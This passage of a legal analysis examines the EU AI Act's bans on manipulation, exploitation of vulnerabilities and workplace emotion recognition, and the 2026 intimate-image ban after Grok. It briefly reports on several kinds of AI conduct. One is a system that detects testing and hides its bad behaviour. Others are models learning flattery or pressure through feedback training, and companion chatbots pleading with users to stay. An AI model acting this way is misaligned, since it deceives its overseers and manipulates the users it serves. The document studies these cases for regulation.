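The critics' most basic objection was perhaps to the harm requirement, which stayed in the Act. Consumer law already prohibited much manipulation without requiring proof of harm, so a ban with a harm test adds less than its place at the head of the Act suggests.

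Another group of critics, Matija Franklin and co-authors, drew on psychology to argue in 2023 that the ban should clearly define "subliminal", "manipulative", "deceptive" and "informed decision". They also wanted the law to protect people's whole psychological profile, beyond the personality traits that Parliament had listed. The legislators did neither. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act defines neither subliminal nor purposefully manipulative techniques, and that the Commission's later guidelines fill the gap. Philosophers agree so little on what manipulation is that leaving the term open may have been the only way to get a text that everyone would sign. It also meant that officials and, eventually, judges would decide what counts as manipulation, rather than elected legislators.

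The critics of emotion recognition got a ban, but a much smaller one than the data protection bodies had asked for.

### What a negotiating record can show

Successive drafts indicate that governments knew by November 2021 that general-purpose systems did not fit the Act, and by December 2022 that a provider might avoid a duty by excluding uses in the manual. Legislators also expected the list of bans to become outdated. Parliament asked for a review of it at least once a year, and the final Act requires the Commission to carry one out. But Smuha points out that the list of bans, unlike the lists of high-risk systems, has no simple update procedure. Adding a ban requires new legislation, as the 2026 ban on intimate images did.

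The drafts also show roughly what was politically possible. Parliament passed a ban on emotion recognition by police as part of a package, but the ban failed in the joint negotiations, so its absence from the Act was a choice. The final bargaining was private, and the published versions do not show whether Parliament gave up the ban in exchange for the model duties or for something unrelated.

There is almost no evidence on whether the rules work. Replacing intent with effect looks like a stronger rule on paper, and it probably is stronger against a company that kept its purposes out of its emails. But someone still has to prove the effect, and if authorities cannot obtain the private conversations, the 2024 ban could produce as few cases as the 2021 proposal would have.

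## The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act forbids manipulation by AI only when several conditions hold at once. The European Commission lists four of them in its 2025 guidelines and then adds a causal link, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fifth:

1. *Market act or use.* Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. *Technique.* The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
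3. *Material distortion.* The technique has the objective or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. *Significant harm.* The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.
5. *Causal link.* A plausible chain runs from the technique through the distorted decision to the harm.

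No kind of product appears in this list. A toy, a banking app and a general chatbot can all break the ban, and a company may sell any of them as long as the system doesn't do what the ban prohibits. The ban is therefore a rule about conduct, but its remedies come from product law. The European Union's 2026 amendments mention withdrawing an AI system from the market, which for a general chatbot would also end every lawful use. The Commission wants authorities to interpret all the Act's bans narrowly because, it says, violations of them interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

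### Supply, use and the three techniques

The first condition is easy to meet. According to the European Commission, a company places a system on the market when it first supplies it commercially in the EU, free or for a fee, whether as a download or through a website. "Use" covers the rest of the system's life, so a chatbot that was lawful at release can break the ban after an update. Researchers may experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory before release, but this exemption does not cover trials in real-world conditions. Open-source systems are not exempt from the bans.

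Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too fast to notice or hiding a voice under music. The Commission also includes "misdirection", drawing a person's attention to one thing so that they miss another. Including misdirection brings "subliminal", the most precise of the three terms, fairly close to ordinary interface design.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed or objectively aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. The Commission's examples are background sound that makes users anxious and messages tailored to a person's weaknesses. A technique can qualify even if the person is fully aware of the influence, as long as they cannot control or resist it. This differs from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, which requires manipulation to be hidden.

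Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. In the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", the Commission applies "purposefully" only to "manipulative", though the word could also be read as applying to "deceptive". The Commission's examples of deception include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice, and a system that detects when it is being tested, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards.

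Since 2 August 2026 chatbots have had to identify themselves to users as AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This notice makes deception less likely but does not rule it out, because someone who knows he is talking to software may still believe false claims it makes about, for example, his pension.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

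The ban requires a "purposefully" manipulative technique, but it also covers systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour. These conditions are compatible because "purposefully" describes the technique, while "objective or effect" describes what happens to people's decisions. For example, a company might deliberately add guilt-inducing messages to make its app feel warmer, without wanting to impair anyone's judgement.

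The European Commission also applies the ban to systems whose makers never chose a manipulative technique, because it accepts that the objective may lie in the system itself. A model may learn manipulation from training texts that contain a lot of it. It may also learn it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly, if flattery or pressure earns good ratings. The Commission separates this kind of objective from the system's intended purpose, since companies write the intended purpose themselves and are unlikely to mention manipulation in it.

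Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission treats *hallucinations*, false statements that a model generates without anyone intending it, similarly. They may fall outside the ban, in particular if the provider has told users about the problem, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. The Future of Privacy Forum summarises this as an exemption for providers that disclose the possibility of hallucinations, but the Commission asks for more than disclosure.

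The guidelines do not explain how to tell a learned technique from an incidental one. Frequency probably matters. A plea in one farewell out of ten thousand would look like an accident, but De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to more than a third of farewells across five companion apps, which is too many to look accidental. The exception also makes the ban work somewhat like negligence law, because a provider has a defence only if it tests and repairs its system. But the article itself contains no such exception, and the Court of Justice could be stricter.

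### Distortion, harm and cause

The test of material distortion comes from consumer law, and the European Commission also uses that law's method for applying it. An authority has to show that the technique could substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed choice, but need not prove that it changed anyone's decision. The authority normally considers an average member of the group affected, but if the system tailors its messages to one person, it may consider that individual instead. This option matters for chatbots, because an average user's reaction is a poor guide to how someone will react to a conversation shaped around their own fears.

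Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. It clearly includes incitement to suicide but not bruises. For cases in between, the Commission suggests considering the harm's severity, duration, reversibility and cumulative effects, as well as the number and vulnerability of the people affected. It accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure.

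The guidelines conflict on how to treat small losses to many people. The number of victims helps determine whether harm is significant, but the effects on each individual should also be "material and significant". If the second statement prevails, a retailer that tricked a million shoppers out of forty euros each could fall outside the ban, despite causing forty million euros of losses.

An authority must then show a plausible link between the technique and the harm, which need not have happened yet. At this stage the Commission also asks whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it, so the company's precautions are assessed a second time. Causes outside the system that the company could neither foresee nor control, such as trouble in a user's personal life, do not count.

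In one of the Commission's examples, a company offers a well-being chatbot to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If the company could expect certain users to follow that advice and come to serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no appropriate precautions, the ban applies even though the company meant well.

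### Lawful persuasion and personalised advertising

Much ordinary persuasion stays outside the ban. The European Commission classes personalised recommendations as persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users can control it. It considers sellers manipulative if they secretly infer customers' emotions and offer them more expensive products when those customers are most likely to buy. Consent can also change the classification, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if its students know about them and freely agree.

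Personalising advertising with AI does not in itself make it manipulative. The Commission considers a breach of the ban less likely where data protection and consumer law are followed, partly because those laws already require transparency. By contrast, a chatbot's advertising would be manipulative if it exploited users' emotional dependency to push them into ruinous purchases.

The harm test leaves some practices outside the ban that many philosophers would still call manipulation. The Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. A rule meant to protect autonomy for its own sake could hardly allow this without the smoker's consent, which the example does not mention.

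### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, materially distorts that person's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The system does not have to use any particular technique. An authority also does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission reasons that people with these vulnerabilities already have less capacity to make such decisions and to protect themselves.

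Even an accurate advertisement might therefore break this ban. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets predatory financial products at desperate people in poor postcodes. The harm threshold is also lower in practice, because a risk that is acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children. Another of the Commission's examples, which rewards children with virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, closely resembles the toy that Margrethe Vestager described in 2021.

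The social and economic category includes people in extreme poverty, ethnic and religious minorities, and migrants, and it can include temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt. A shop chatbot that steers an indebted customer to a costly instalment plan could fall under it if the harm is significant. The guidelines exclude targeting people by their brand of phone. They also exclude exploiting loneliness, on the ground that anyone may be lonely, so an authority would have to bring such a case under the general ban on manipulation. The exclusion of loneliness may be the most important limit in the guidelines for companion chatbots.

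Accidental disadvantage isn't automatically exploitation. If biased training data makes a system treat poor customers worse, the provider has not necessarily broken the ban. But the provider has broken it if they know about the unlawful discrimination and the significant harm likely to follow, and do nothing to correct the discrimination.

### What providers of general-purpose systems must do

Paragraph 40 of the guidelines applies the bans to general-purpose systems and divides the duties between providers and deployers. The European Commission expects providers to build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against foreseeable prohibited behaviour and misuse, as long as the safeguards are feasible and proportionate. For a chatbot, this could mean safer design, technical filters, restrictions on use and more control for users. Providers should also forbid prohibited practices in their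 terms of use and give deployers suitable instructions, including on human oversight. Deployers must not bypass the safeguards.

How much each company has to do depends on what it controls. Suppose a start-up builds a companion app on another firm's model. The start-up can delete its instruction telling the model to keep users talking and test how the app ends conversations, but it probably cannot retrain the model.

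This approach closes a loophole in the Council's 2022 draft, which let a provider avoid certain duties by excluding high-risk uses in its manual. Under paragraph 40, the exclusion is one of several steps the provider must take. An exclusion alone would do little against manipulation, because a contract can forbid a customer to read employees' emotions, but a chatbot can manipulate people without the customer doing anything to cause it.

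The guidelines' paragraph on safeguards has weak legal status because the guidelines aren't binding and Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention safeguards. Legislators did write "reasonable and adequate" safeguards into the 2026 rules on intimate images. A provider's lawyer could therefore argue that legislators know how to impose such a duty and chose not to here. A victim's lawyer could use the same omission to argue that good safeguards are no defence.

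### Case B under the ban

In case B, a user tells a general chatbot that he is going to bed, and it begs him to stay. Suppose he is an adult with no disability who talks to it every night.

The supply condition is met because the company offers the chatbot in the EU. A prohibited technique is harder to prove. A plea in plain words isn't subliminal. To show that it is purposefully manipulative, an authority would want evidence of a pattern, which it could get by sending the chatbot hundreds of scripted goodbyes and examining a sample of real conversations. Training records might also show that the company rewarded longer sessions. The company would probably reply that the pleas were incidental, and it would then need records of its tests and fixes to support that claim.

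The ban might also cover "I need you" as deception if the statement is untrue. But the chatbot has to disclose that it is AI, and a user who takes the line as play-acting has not been deceived by it.

The company probably has the best evidence of material distortion. It can compare how long users stay after a plea to stay with how long they stay after a simple "good night". A large difference would show influence, but not necessarily an impaired ability to decide, since a good joke might keep them up just as long. Accounts from users who wanted to leave but felt too guilty would be more telling.

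The case is most likely to fail on harm, because one late night is not significant harm. The European Commission gives two examples of companion apps. The first, which illustrates significant psychological harm, uses emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The second is human-like and engaging but not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so the ban does not cover it. To show that case B resembles the first example, an authority would need something like months of usage records together with medical evidence of lost sleep or a decline in mental health.

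The authority would also have to show that the chatbot contributed to the decline. A man may talk to a chatbot every night because he was already depressed. Comparing heavy users with light users does not show whether the depression or the heavy use came first, and researchers cannot ethically run an experiment that they expect to seriously harm participants. The authority's case would be stronger if the man's condition worsened after an update made the chatbot clingier. To show that the harm was foreseeable, the authority could point to complaints the company received, its internal test results and published audits of similar apps.

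There is no breach on the bare facts. A long pattern of pleading, a documented decline and a company that ignored warnings would make a plausible but difficult case. If the user were fifteen, the authority could rely on the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, where the Commission specifically mentions human-like systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children. The authority would still have to prove significant harm, but not that the pleas impaired an informed decision.

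### When enforcement began

European Commission documents give different dates for the start of enforcement. The Commission's guidelines say that the chapters on governance, enforcement and penalties apply from 2 August 2025, but its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that the rules on enforcing the bans apply only from 2 August 2026.

The Act's staggered timetable explains the difference. The chapters on penalties and national authorities applied from August 2025, so fines existed in law and governments had to name their authorities by then. The chapter on market surveillance, which contains the procedures for investigating AI systems and the right to complain to an authority, applied from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which is therefore the better date for the start of working public enforcement. According to the guidelines,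 people affected by a prohibited practice could already ask a national court for an injunction from February 2025.

Many governments were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

The authority responsible for case B would depend on who made the model. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally has sole authority over a chatbot if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the chatbot and its underlying model. If a start-up built the chatbot on someone else's model, a national authority would normally be responsible. The AI Office can request information, carry out inspections, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. If a national authority asks the Office to act on a system that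 only the Office may supervise, the Office has four months to say whether it will. The European Commission announced that the Office has also opened an online tool for anyone to complain about the systems it supervises.

AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) recorded no reports of formal action under any of the AI Act's bans as of April 2026. This is weak evidence about the quality of the ban on manipulation, because the public enforcement system was not yet operating, and an investigation opened in August 2026 could easily last beyond the end of the year. The Commission had already opened a formal investigation into generative AI under other EU digital laws in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

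### The Commission's first review

In its first yearly review of the bans, published in May 2026, the European Commission set two conditions for considering a change to the list. A new or emerging practice outside the list must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU laws must leave a gap in addressing it. The second condition makes new bans on commercial manipulation less likely, because consumer law already covers much of it.

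Most of the member states at a consultation meeting in May 2025 saw no need to amend the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They pointed out that the bans had only just begun to apply and there were few concrete cases to judge them by. Their answers therefore show more caution about changing an untested law than satisfaction with how it works.

A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed additional bans. The Commission counted those who did not comment as content with the existing list. The figure is therefore a poor measure of support for the existing bans, although it suggests limited demand for new ones.

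AI companions and mental-support chatbots came up repeatedly. One government asked whether therapy chatbots that are not medical devices should count as high-risk. The Commission replied that the most harmful ones might already break the bans on manipulation and exploitation, while most of the others fit no existing high-risk category unless they recognise emotions. It decided to monitor these chatbots and collect more evidence. It took the same approach to addictive design and to *dark patterns*, which are interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices. It noted that consumer and platform law may also cover these.

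The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It found about 30% relevant enough to analyse in detail. Around two thirds of those, or roughly 760, either fell under Article 5 or deserved assessment as possible candidates for it. The Commission gives no separate figure for manipulation, and its examples of incidents that the bans might already cover concern biometric identification and emotion recognition at work.

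AI-assisted fraud could fall under the bans on manipulation and exploitation if the victim's loss is significant and plausibly linked to the AI system. The Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" in such cases. It found a clear gap for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, because these harm the people depicted without manipulating them into doing anything. Legislators adopted separate bans on such material in July 2026.

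The incident data provide little information about AI companions. The database mostly collects incidents that the media have covered worldwide, and it publishes only short summaries. The media may report a death after months of conversations with a chatbot, but they almost certainly won't cover a man who loses an hour's sleep every night because his chatbot sends messages begging him to stay.

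## The ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act forbids supplying or using an AI system to infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The European Commission adds that the system must work from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. An authority therefore has to establish what the software infers, what data it uses and where it is used. It doesn't have to prove that the software harmed anyone or changed anyone's decision, which is the hardest part of enforcing the ban on manipulation.

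The Commission defines workplaces and education broadly. A workplace can be a shop, a car or a video call, and the ban protects volunteers, the self-employed and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes private colleges, vocational training and admissions tests.

### Weak science and unequal power

One reason for the ban is doubt about whether emotion recognition is reliable. Parliament had raised this doubt, and the Commission cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues in support of it. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) concludes that some facial movements tend to accompany certain emotions, but not consistently enough to diagnose an emotion regardless of context.

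Even a fairly good detector makes many mistakes when the emotion is uncommon. Suppose call-centre staff are frustrated in 100 of 1,000 calls, and the software flags 70% of those calls and wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. Only 70 of its 250 flags, or 28%, are correct.

Emotion detectors may improve. In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, Prégent (2026) cites surveys that report significant gains in controlled conditions for systems that combine face, voice, behaviour and bodily signals. Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, also argues that Barrett's criticism applies to the idea that each emotion has a fixed signature. It does not rule out accurate detectors, because a system that adapts to individuals and contexts wouldn't need fixed signatures.

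The other reason for the ban is the unequal power between employers and workers, and between schools and students, which better software would not change. The Leiden University article *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) says that the Act restricts emotion recognition largely because today's systems are unreliable. That understates the role of unequal power, which the Act's recitals also give as a reason.

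Prégent argues that more accurate emotion detectors could do more harm. A teacher hides her frustration so as not to discourage a struggling pupil, and a nurse sounds calm so that a patient feels safe. These expressions work partly because other people cannot see exactly what the teacher or nurse feels. A school with an accurate detector might judge the teacher on whether she felt irritated instead of how well she contained it. Prégent accepts that exposing hidden feelings can sometimes prevent harm, for instance when politeness conceals hostility, but thinks that too much would be lost if this became routine. Her argument is most convincing where an institution acts on the readings, so it supports banning employers from using them better than it supports banning software that could produce them.

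Leiden University describes a scenario in which a hospital's system flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable and her employer stops her from operating. She is going through a divorce but insists that she can do her job. The ban might not protect her, because its safety exception covers threats to life and health. The Commission would let an employer measure stress in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, and a hospital could argue that surgery is similar. But the hospital would have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and a conversation with a colleague would probably be enough.

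*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on psychological vocabulary in AI governance, criticises the Act for doubting the science of emotion recognition while keeping the term as a legal category. It suggests "biometric pattern classification" instead, but that phrase would also describe a fingerprint lock. The ban can apply to software that claims to read emotions whether or not it succeeds, just as a law can forbid people to sell horoscopes as medical advice without endorsing astrology.

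### What the ban covers

The Commission's examples show how small a change can take a system outside the ban.

| Inside the ban | Outside the ban | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking call-centre workers' anger by voice | Tracking their customers' anger by voice | Whose emotion it is |
| Inferring emotions from the way someone types | Inferring emotions from what someone writes | The input |
| Inferring that an employee is sad | Detecting that a driver is tired | Emotion or physical state |
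| Concluding that a newsreader is happy | Counting how often a newsreader smiles | Whether the system infers an emotion |
| A school requiring a language app that reads emotions | A learner choosing the app privately | The setting |
| Measuring anxiety during an online exam | Tracking students' gaze to catch cheating | The function |
| Monitoring staff for burnout | Helping an autistic employee understand colleagues | The medical exception |

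Biometric emotion recognition outside the ban still counts as high-risk, and those who use it must inform the people exposed to it. The ban on manipulation can also apply if a seller uses customers' emotions against them.

Customers and staff are hard to separate in a call centre because both voices are on the same recording. The Commission accepts that a system aimed at other people may incidentally pick up some employees' emotions, as when a system that detects aggression in a stadium also films the security guards. The deployer must try to avoid this and ensure that staff do not suffer for it. But a manager could rank workers by how angry their callers sounded. That would use emotion recognition to judge workers without inferring any worker's emotion, and the wording of the ban does not seem to cover it.

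Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that the Act lists pain and fatigue as physical states but doesn't specify whether stress is a physical state or an emotion. The Commission rejects general stress monitoring at work, which implies it treats stress as an emotion. The paper describes a headband that uses brain waves to detect when a worker briefly falls asleep. If the same headband reported stress, its maker would probably need the safety exception.

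Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions "emotions or intentions", while the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* series therefore concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions. It gives the example of software that predicts from an employee's face on video calls that she is about to resign. The Commission and the Dutch Data Protection Authority read the ban as including intentions. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since such a prediction would often depend on inferring that the employee is unhappy.

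The distinction between a smile and happiness is probably the easiest to abuse. Bird & Bird's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, written before the guidelines, asked whether a system counts as emotion recognition if it detects a smile and a human concludes that the person is happy. The newsreader example suggests that it does not. The Commission says companies cannot escape the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", but a supermarket that counts its cashiers' smiles and disciplines those who smile least gets much of what a happiness score would give it. Managers could always see who smiled, but software can monitor every cashier for the whole shift.

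The Commission also permits a call centre to use emotion recognition for personal training if the personnel department never sees the results and they have no effect on the working relationship. A court would have to reconcile this with the article, which makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

### The loophole for written text

Critics soon looked for loopholes in the ban. Prégent (2025) asked whether there was one in a short journal piece, *Is there not an obvious loophole in the AI act’s ban*, and Horiuchi examines the gap between biometric data and text in detail. He imagines an employer who receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score could come from a wearable device that reads neural signals or from software that analyzes the applicant's writing and old posts. Both scores are equally accurate and lead to the same hiring decision, but on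 the Commission's interpretation only the score from the wearable can fall under the ban.

The ban itself does not contain the biometric limit. The Commission takes it from the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems, so that the Act's rules on emotion recognition have a similar scope. The Court of Justice could reject that reading and extend the ban to cover systems that infer emotions from text. It could also narrow the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a recital ties the Act's concept of biometric data to data protection law, where the term covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. If the Court applied that definition, the ban would not cover the many emotion detectors that cannot identify anyone.

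There is little reason to trust inferences from text more than inferences from faces. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with the people's own reports at an average of 0.29, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The study tested personality rather than emotion, but an employer could use either kind of score to reject someone.

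A system could decline to answer when it is unsure, as *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) proposes. This research, which mostly uses text, provides a statistical limit on average loss across dialogues, but not on the error rate among the predictions the system makes, which is what matters to a worker whose name is on a list.

The best defence of limiting the ban to biometric data is that a broader ban would be unmanageable. Language models respond to emotion in ordinary conversation. If an employee types an angry message and the office chatbot apologises, the chatbot has arguably inferred her anger. A ban covering text could therefore put the legality of almost every workplace chatbot in doubt.

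Horiuchi suggests a way to include text without going that far. His rule would apply when someone presents or uses an AI output as evidence of an identifiable person's mental state, whatever the input. The ability to produce such an output would not be enough. A list of frustrated employees would qualify, while an ordinary apology from a chatbot probably would not. Under this scheme, which nobody has tested in practice, most uses in employment decisions would remain legal but would require validation, independent review and a way to contest the result.

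The biometric limit also becomes harder to defend as chatbots gain voice features. A voice assistant that speaks more gently when a worker sounds upset is inferring an emotion from biometric data at work. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) observes that conversational agents increasingly rely on such inferences, even when nobody markets them as emotion recognition tools. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers emotion recognition as a secondary function. If it does, companies may have to stop office assistants from responding to a worker's tone of voice, but if it doesn't, vendors have a reason to present emotion detectors as secondary functions of other products.

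Other laws can cover some of what the ban leaves out. EU countries may pass stricter rules to protect workers, and unions can negotiate them in collective agreements. Since 2 December 2026, countries have also had to apply an EU directive on platform work, such as delivering food through an app. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process any personal data on workers' emotional or psychological state, whether it comes from a voice or a text message.

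### Case A: one typed question

In case A, a call centre uses a general voice model for transcription, and a manager asks it which staff sounded frustrated that week. She is asking about employees' emotions at work, without a medical or safety reason. On the Commission's reading, the vendor's terms are no defence. If she acts within the company's procedures, the company is normally the deployer, rather than the manager. A single question can be enough to breach the ban, though it would presumably lead to a smaller fine than daily monitoring.

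The employer's best defence is that the list of frustrated staff was based only on their words. Some transcription products turn speech into text and then have a language model read the transcript. The Commission's exclusion for written text would probably apply to these products, though this is not certain because its example concerns the style or tone of an article. Other products process the sound directly, so a worker's pitch or pace can affect the answer. The same question and the same list of names could therefore be lawful in one call centre and unlawful in another, and the manager may not know which kind of product she is using.

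An investigator could test this by having a synthetic voice read the same words in a flat tone. If the model then names different people, it was using the sound of their voices. If the names stay the same, the words alone may have been enough. The investigator would want to repeat the test, because these models can give different answers to the same question.

The vendor has weaker duties. The Commission recognises that the provider of a general-purpose system may not know where its customers use emotion recognition, or whether an exception applies. Such a provider may rely mainly on terms that exclude the prohibited use and instructions that explain the limits. It does not have to monitor everything its customers do, but it must act if it learns of misuse, for example from a complaint or from checks on a platform it runs.

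A footnote in the guidelines suggests a stricter test for vendors, under which a system may qualify when it goes on sale merely because it can infer emotions. Read literally, this could prevent companies from selling many general voice models to employers. The recital on emotion recognition, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, instead refers to systems "intended to be used" to detect emotions at work or in education. A court would probably prefer that wording, since a test based only on capability would make the Commission's separate advice for general-purpose systems largely pointless.

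How much a vendor should do depends on what it knows. A company that sells specifically to call centres knows where its product will be used, and its software may already label each speaker as agent or caller. The company could make the software refuse questions about agents' moods but still answer questions about callers. This safeguard seems feasible and proportionate enough for the Commission to expect it. A developer that supplies the underlying model to many industries often cannot tell an employee's voice from a customer's.

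Such a filter would not stop every attempt. The manager could ask which agents need coaching on their tone, and the model might give her the same names. A stricter filter would catch more of these questions but would also block some lawful training.

### Vendors and authorities

European authorities had acted against emotion recognition at work before the AI Act existed. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in customers' and employees' voices. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority found breaches of several data protection principles and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The authority also required a separate weighing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position.

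The Hungarian authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. Data protection law regulates conduct, and here it protected people at both ends of the call. In principle it can also cover emotions inferred from text. The AI Act's ban adds certainty, because an employer can no longer argue that its business interests outweigh its workers' privacy.

Some suppliers had also withdrawn emotion recognition features before the ban applied in February 2025. Microsoft, for example, removed them from its face-analysis service in 2022. Withdrawals after the ban applied would therefore not necessarily be effects of it.

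There seems to be no systematic comparison of other vendors' products before and after the ban, so nobody can say with confidence whether these vendors mostly withdrew, renamed or redesigned them. In April 2025 Wolters Kluwer named HireVue, Cognisess, Emotiv and Cogito among companies that had developed technology said to reveal employees' emotional or mental states, but this does not show that any of them broke the ban. About a year later, the trade publication UC Today asked in a headline why vendors were still selling emotion recognition for work. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* told buyers that the difference between emotion recognition and sentiment analysis would decide who gets fined. That gives vendors a reason to switch to analysing text, but it does not show how many did.

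The Dutch Data Protection Authority has done some of the most visible work on interpreting the ban. It asked for public comments in 2024, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, replied in *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* that emotion recognition systems are "categorically flawed". The authority published a summary of the responses in February 2025, according to Werner (2025) in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*. MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* reports that the authority has also called emotion recognition "dubious and risky", in a warning that mentions its use in customer service and wearables. Much of that use is outside the ban.

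UC Today reported in spring 2026 that people were filing complaints, and it expected the first major case that year. It named the Workplace Relations Commission as the enforcer in Ireland and the data protection authority, CNIL, in France. No decision under the ban appears to have become public by early December 2026, but the Act's procedures for investigating AI systems had applied for only four months.

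The ban gives vendors and employers a clear reason to drop dedicated emotion detectors, which a labour inspector has a good chance of finding. In case A, by contrast, the employer bought an ordinary transcription service, and the main evidence is a line in a log of the manager's questions. An inspector would have little reason to ask for that log unless someone on the manager's list found out about it.

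## The 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images

The newest ban in the AI Act covers sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. It does not concern manipulation, but it is the first of the Act's bans that legislators drafted with general-purpose systems in mind. Its test depends on a provider's safeguards, and legislators could try to copy that test for manipulation.

### Grok and the route to a ban

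On 29 December 2025 the social network X gave its users a tool for editing photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. SpaceDaily reported that users could alter pictures of real people with prompts such as "remove her clothes". According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* (2026), X limited the tool to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers to undressing people in photographs on 14 January.

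The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. It also reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, had used a statistical model to estimate just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children. About 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Both totals cover "sexualised" images, a wider category than nudity.

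The EU's Digital Services Act already applied to X. It requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle therefore asks whether Europe needs new bans or should enforce the rules it has.

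Enforcing the Digital Services Act might have been enough for Grok. But *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) points out that the Act binds platforms and search engines, so it does not apply to the maker of a stand-alone "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs.

Legislators could attach a ban to the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify and postpone parts of EU digital law, which the European Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025. Spain suggested adding the ban. Governments' replies appear in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Belgium and Ireland were in favour, though Ireland wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended effects. Slovenia supported Spain but warned against duplicating existing law, and Finland opposed any addition that might delay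 the package.

The Council adopted its position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that negotiators reached a deal in May and that Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57. The original Act took more than three years. The ban probably moved faster because governments needed the rest of the package before August, when the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights network EDRi, accepts that the harms are severe but objects that legislators put new bans into a file presented as technical simplification, although the Act has its own procedure for reviewing bans.

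### Who breaks the ban

The European Union's regulation of July 2026 added two bans to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

Article 5(1a) then narrows both bans. A provider breaks them if making such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider without that purpose breaks them only if two further conditions hold:

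- *A predictable output.* The system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
- *Missing safeguards.* The provider lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

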